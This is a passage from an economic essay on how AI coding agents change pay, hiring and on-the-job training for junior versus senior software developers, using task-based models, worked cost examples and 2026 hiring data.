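Autor and Thompson's framework, which they tested on bookkeepers, predicts that pay rises when machines take a job's inexpert tasks and falls when they take its expert ones. Whether basic coding is an expert task depends on who is doing it. A senior programmer at the shop could easily correct the page-count formula. Her expert work is deciding whether the website and the phone app should share one formula, and noticing that a customer with no orders still needs a page. For a junior in her first year, the formula may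 be the hardest thing she can do unaided. If the agent does it, she is left with work that other staff could do, such as checking that the site's pages look right. The same agent can therefore make the senior more valuable and the junior less so.

| What agents take over | Pay | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The easier tasks, so that only experts can do the rest | Rises | Fall, starting with beginners |
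| The easier tasks, while customers want far more software | Rises | Rise |
| The hardest tasks, so that most people can do the rest | Falls | Rise, as newcomers arrive |
| Nearly everything | Falls | Fall |

The second row fits experienced developers best. Their numbers have grown and senior developers' pay has jumped, according to *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The article covers research by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and Girls Who Code, which teaches programming. The payroll data show little change in base pay, and Crane and Soto find no break in coders' average wages. But base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a senior developer's income, and an average over all coders could hide a rise for some.

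There are fewer beginners, and their pay hasn't clearly fallen. If agents had let anybody do beginners' work, the framework would predict more beginners at lower pay. After ChatGPT came out, young developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers', although the difference has since narrowed. As with the clerks' raise, part of this may only reflect which workers are still employed.

The first row fits beginners better. On this reading, "software developer" is one job, agents now do its easier tasks, and beginners no longer qualify for the rest. The researcher Lichtenberg interviewed says something similar: "The bar is going up." The framework's equations can't quite produce this result because they leave out juniors who did only the easy tasks, as they did clerks who only added columns.

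The data can't yet rule out that the work has become inexpert, because employers seldom cut salaries, even for new hires. If a junior's work became worth much less than the usual starting salary, companies might stop hiring juniors for several years before they offered lower pay. That would look the same as a rising bar. Falling starting salaries later, or many people with little training getting jobs as Cherny's "builders", would suggest that the work had become inexpert.

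The effect of AI on young workers' employment may depend on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they use AI to learn, check or improve their own work. This is close to the difference between substitute and complement use in the learning experiments. Young workers' employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in how much people handed over tasks, but showed no such fall where people mostly worked alongside the AI.

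They suggest that LLMs replace written knowledge, which is most of what a graduate brings, and help people who have learned from experience what nobody wrote down. At the shop, this unwritten knowledge includes the fact that the phone app has its own copy of the formula. The evidence for their explanation is thin. Once they allow for education, the link between written knowledge and young workers' losses is no longer clear, although the link between experience-based knowledge and older workers' gains remains.

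### Who pays for a beginner's first year

Companies that pay to train beginners have long risked losing them to other employers once they become useful, and AI coding agents make this problem worse.

Suppose the online shop pays a junior $80,000 in her first year, and she takes up $20,000 worth of a senior's time. Her routine fixes that year are worth $70,000, so the shop loses $30,000. From her second year, her work is worth $125,000 a year and the shop pays her $110,000, so it gains $15,000 a year and recovers its loss by the end of her third year.

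Now an agent does the routine fixes for almost nothing. The junior's first-year work might add only $10,000 to what the agent would have done anyway, so the shop loses $90,000. It needs six years to recover that, and during that time a rival that never paid for her training can offer her $120,000. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly write that AI may be automating the checkable tasks that "historically justified entry-level headcount."

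The economist Gary Becker argued that trainees pay for skills they can take elsewhere by accepting low wages while they learn. In this example, the junior's first-year pay would have to fall from $80,000 to $20,000 to bring the shop's loss back to $30,000. Few graduates could live on that, and in many American states it would be below the minimum wage for full-time work.

AI could also make beginners cheaper to train. If an assistant answered most of the questions that used to interrupt the senior, the cost of the senior's time might fall to $5,000. If the junior could also direct agents well enough to add $60,000 of value in her first year, the shop would lose $25,000, less than before. So the size of the loss depends largely on whether a beginner with an agent produces something that a senior with an agent wouldn't have produced anyway. The experiment with the tic-tac-toe game isn't encouraging,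 because a company could get the weaker students' games from the agent without hiring anyone.

In a 2026 conference talk, *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, Alasdair Allan argues that AI tools hold back juniors' skills and so threaten the supply of engineers who can oversee the tools. A drop in entry-level hiring would compound this loss. If 20% fewer people enter the profession and each is 10% less likely to become a capable senior, the supply of new seniors falls by 28%.

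Nobody would quickly notice a shortfall of new programmers. If programmers' careers last 30 years, a profession of 2.5 million needs about 83,000 newcomers a year to stay the same size. A 20% shortfall in one year is about 17,000 people, less than 1% of the profession. After ten years, the shortfall would be about 170,000 people, or 7%, all missing from the group that was just becoming senior. Some people may be starting later, but the declines among developers in their late twenties and early thirties suggest that most of the missing beginners have not yet entered the profession.

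A shortage of experienced programmers would matter only if companies still needed as many of them. On the obsolescence view, agents will be checking one another's code by then, and a company that trained juniors in 2026 will have wasted its money. No company can be sure, and each would prefer that others paid to train the next seniors. Ideally a profession would train somewhat more people than it expects to need, because a shortage that takes years to fix is worse than paying some extra salaries.

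### What employers and graduates did in 2026

American listings for software jobs rose by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, according to Tech Times UK. Listings for beginners fell by 27% over four years, according to Lichtenberg. Listings are a rough guide to hiring, because AI makes it easy for companies to post jobs they have little intention of filling. The four-year comparison also starts during a collapse in software listings at all levels, which fell by more than half on the job site Indeed over 2022 and 2023, so part of the 27% fall isn't specific to beginners.

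The outlook seems better in Britain. The Global Recruiter's *Tech “Job-pocalypse” Exaggerated says CodeYourFuture* (2026) reports that 48% of firms there plan to expand in software. But CodeYourFuture trains people for technology jobs, so it has an interest in encouraging applicants, and a firm can expand without hiring beginners.

Small companies may be hiring some of the graduates that big ones no longer want. Hollingsworth and Forster describe Jack Zemke, who sent out hundreds of applications before he graduated from Tulane University and got no answer to most of them. After he described a group project, an AI-powered search tool, at an engineering conference, a civil engineering firm hired him as what an employee there called "essentially an evangelist" for AI. If many graduates follow this route, the payroll data exaggerate the decline, because ADP's sample has so few small firms.

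Zemke's story also illustrates the training problem. After a year he left the engineering firm for an AI startup, which gained an employee whose experience the firm had paid for. A graduate who is the AI expert at a small firm may also have no senior programmer to learn from. He would get plenty of practice, but nobody would tell him that his page count is wrong for customers with no orders.

Beginners who do get programming jobs use LLMs for most of their work. The 75 early-career engineers whom Alencar and colleagues surveyed used them for coding, debugging, testing and documentation, and most said that university had taught them little about using LLMs in practice. Colleges are now adding training in AI tools and trying out internships with particular businesses. An internship moves some of the cost of the first year from the employer to the student and the college, which is close to Becker's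 solution, but it helps only if interns fix some bugs themselves. *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey in which many experienced developers were also anxious about their careers.

### Clerks weren't trainee accountants

The clerks who lost their jobs to software probably didn't become accountants, because accountants usually need a degree and most clerical workers don't have one. Nobody seems to have followed individual clerks to check.

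The loss of clerks' jobs hurt the clerks, but accountancy didn't rely on those jobs to train its experts. Firms could cut a third of the clerks' jobs while universities went on producing accountants. Programming has no separate training route. A degree teaches people to write code, but they become senior programmers by working for years as junior ones. When agents take over the routine work, the people who lose it are the ones the profession needs as its future experts.

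The supply of new accountants shrank when business students turned to finance, and computer science students also have reasons to choose other fields. Hollingsworth and Forster note that recent graduates in philosophy and art history now have higher employment rates than those in computer science. High pay for senior developers should eventually attract people back, but someone who enrolls in 2027 will graduate in about 2031 and will still need a company to give her a first job.
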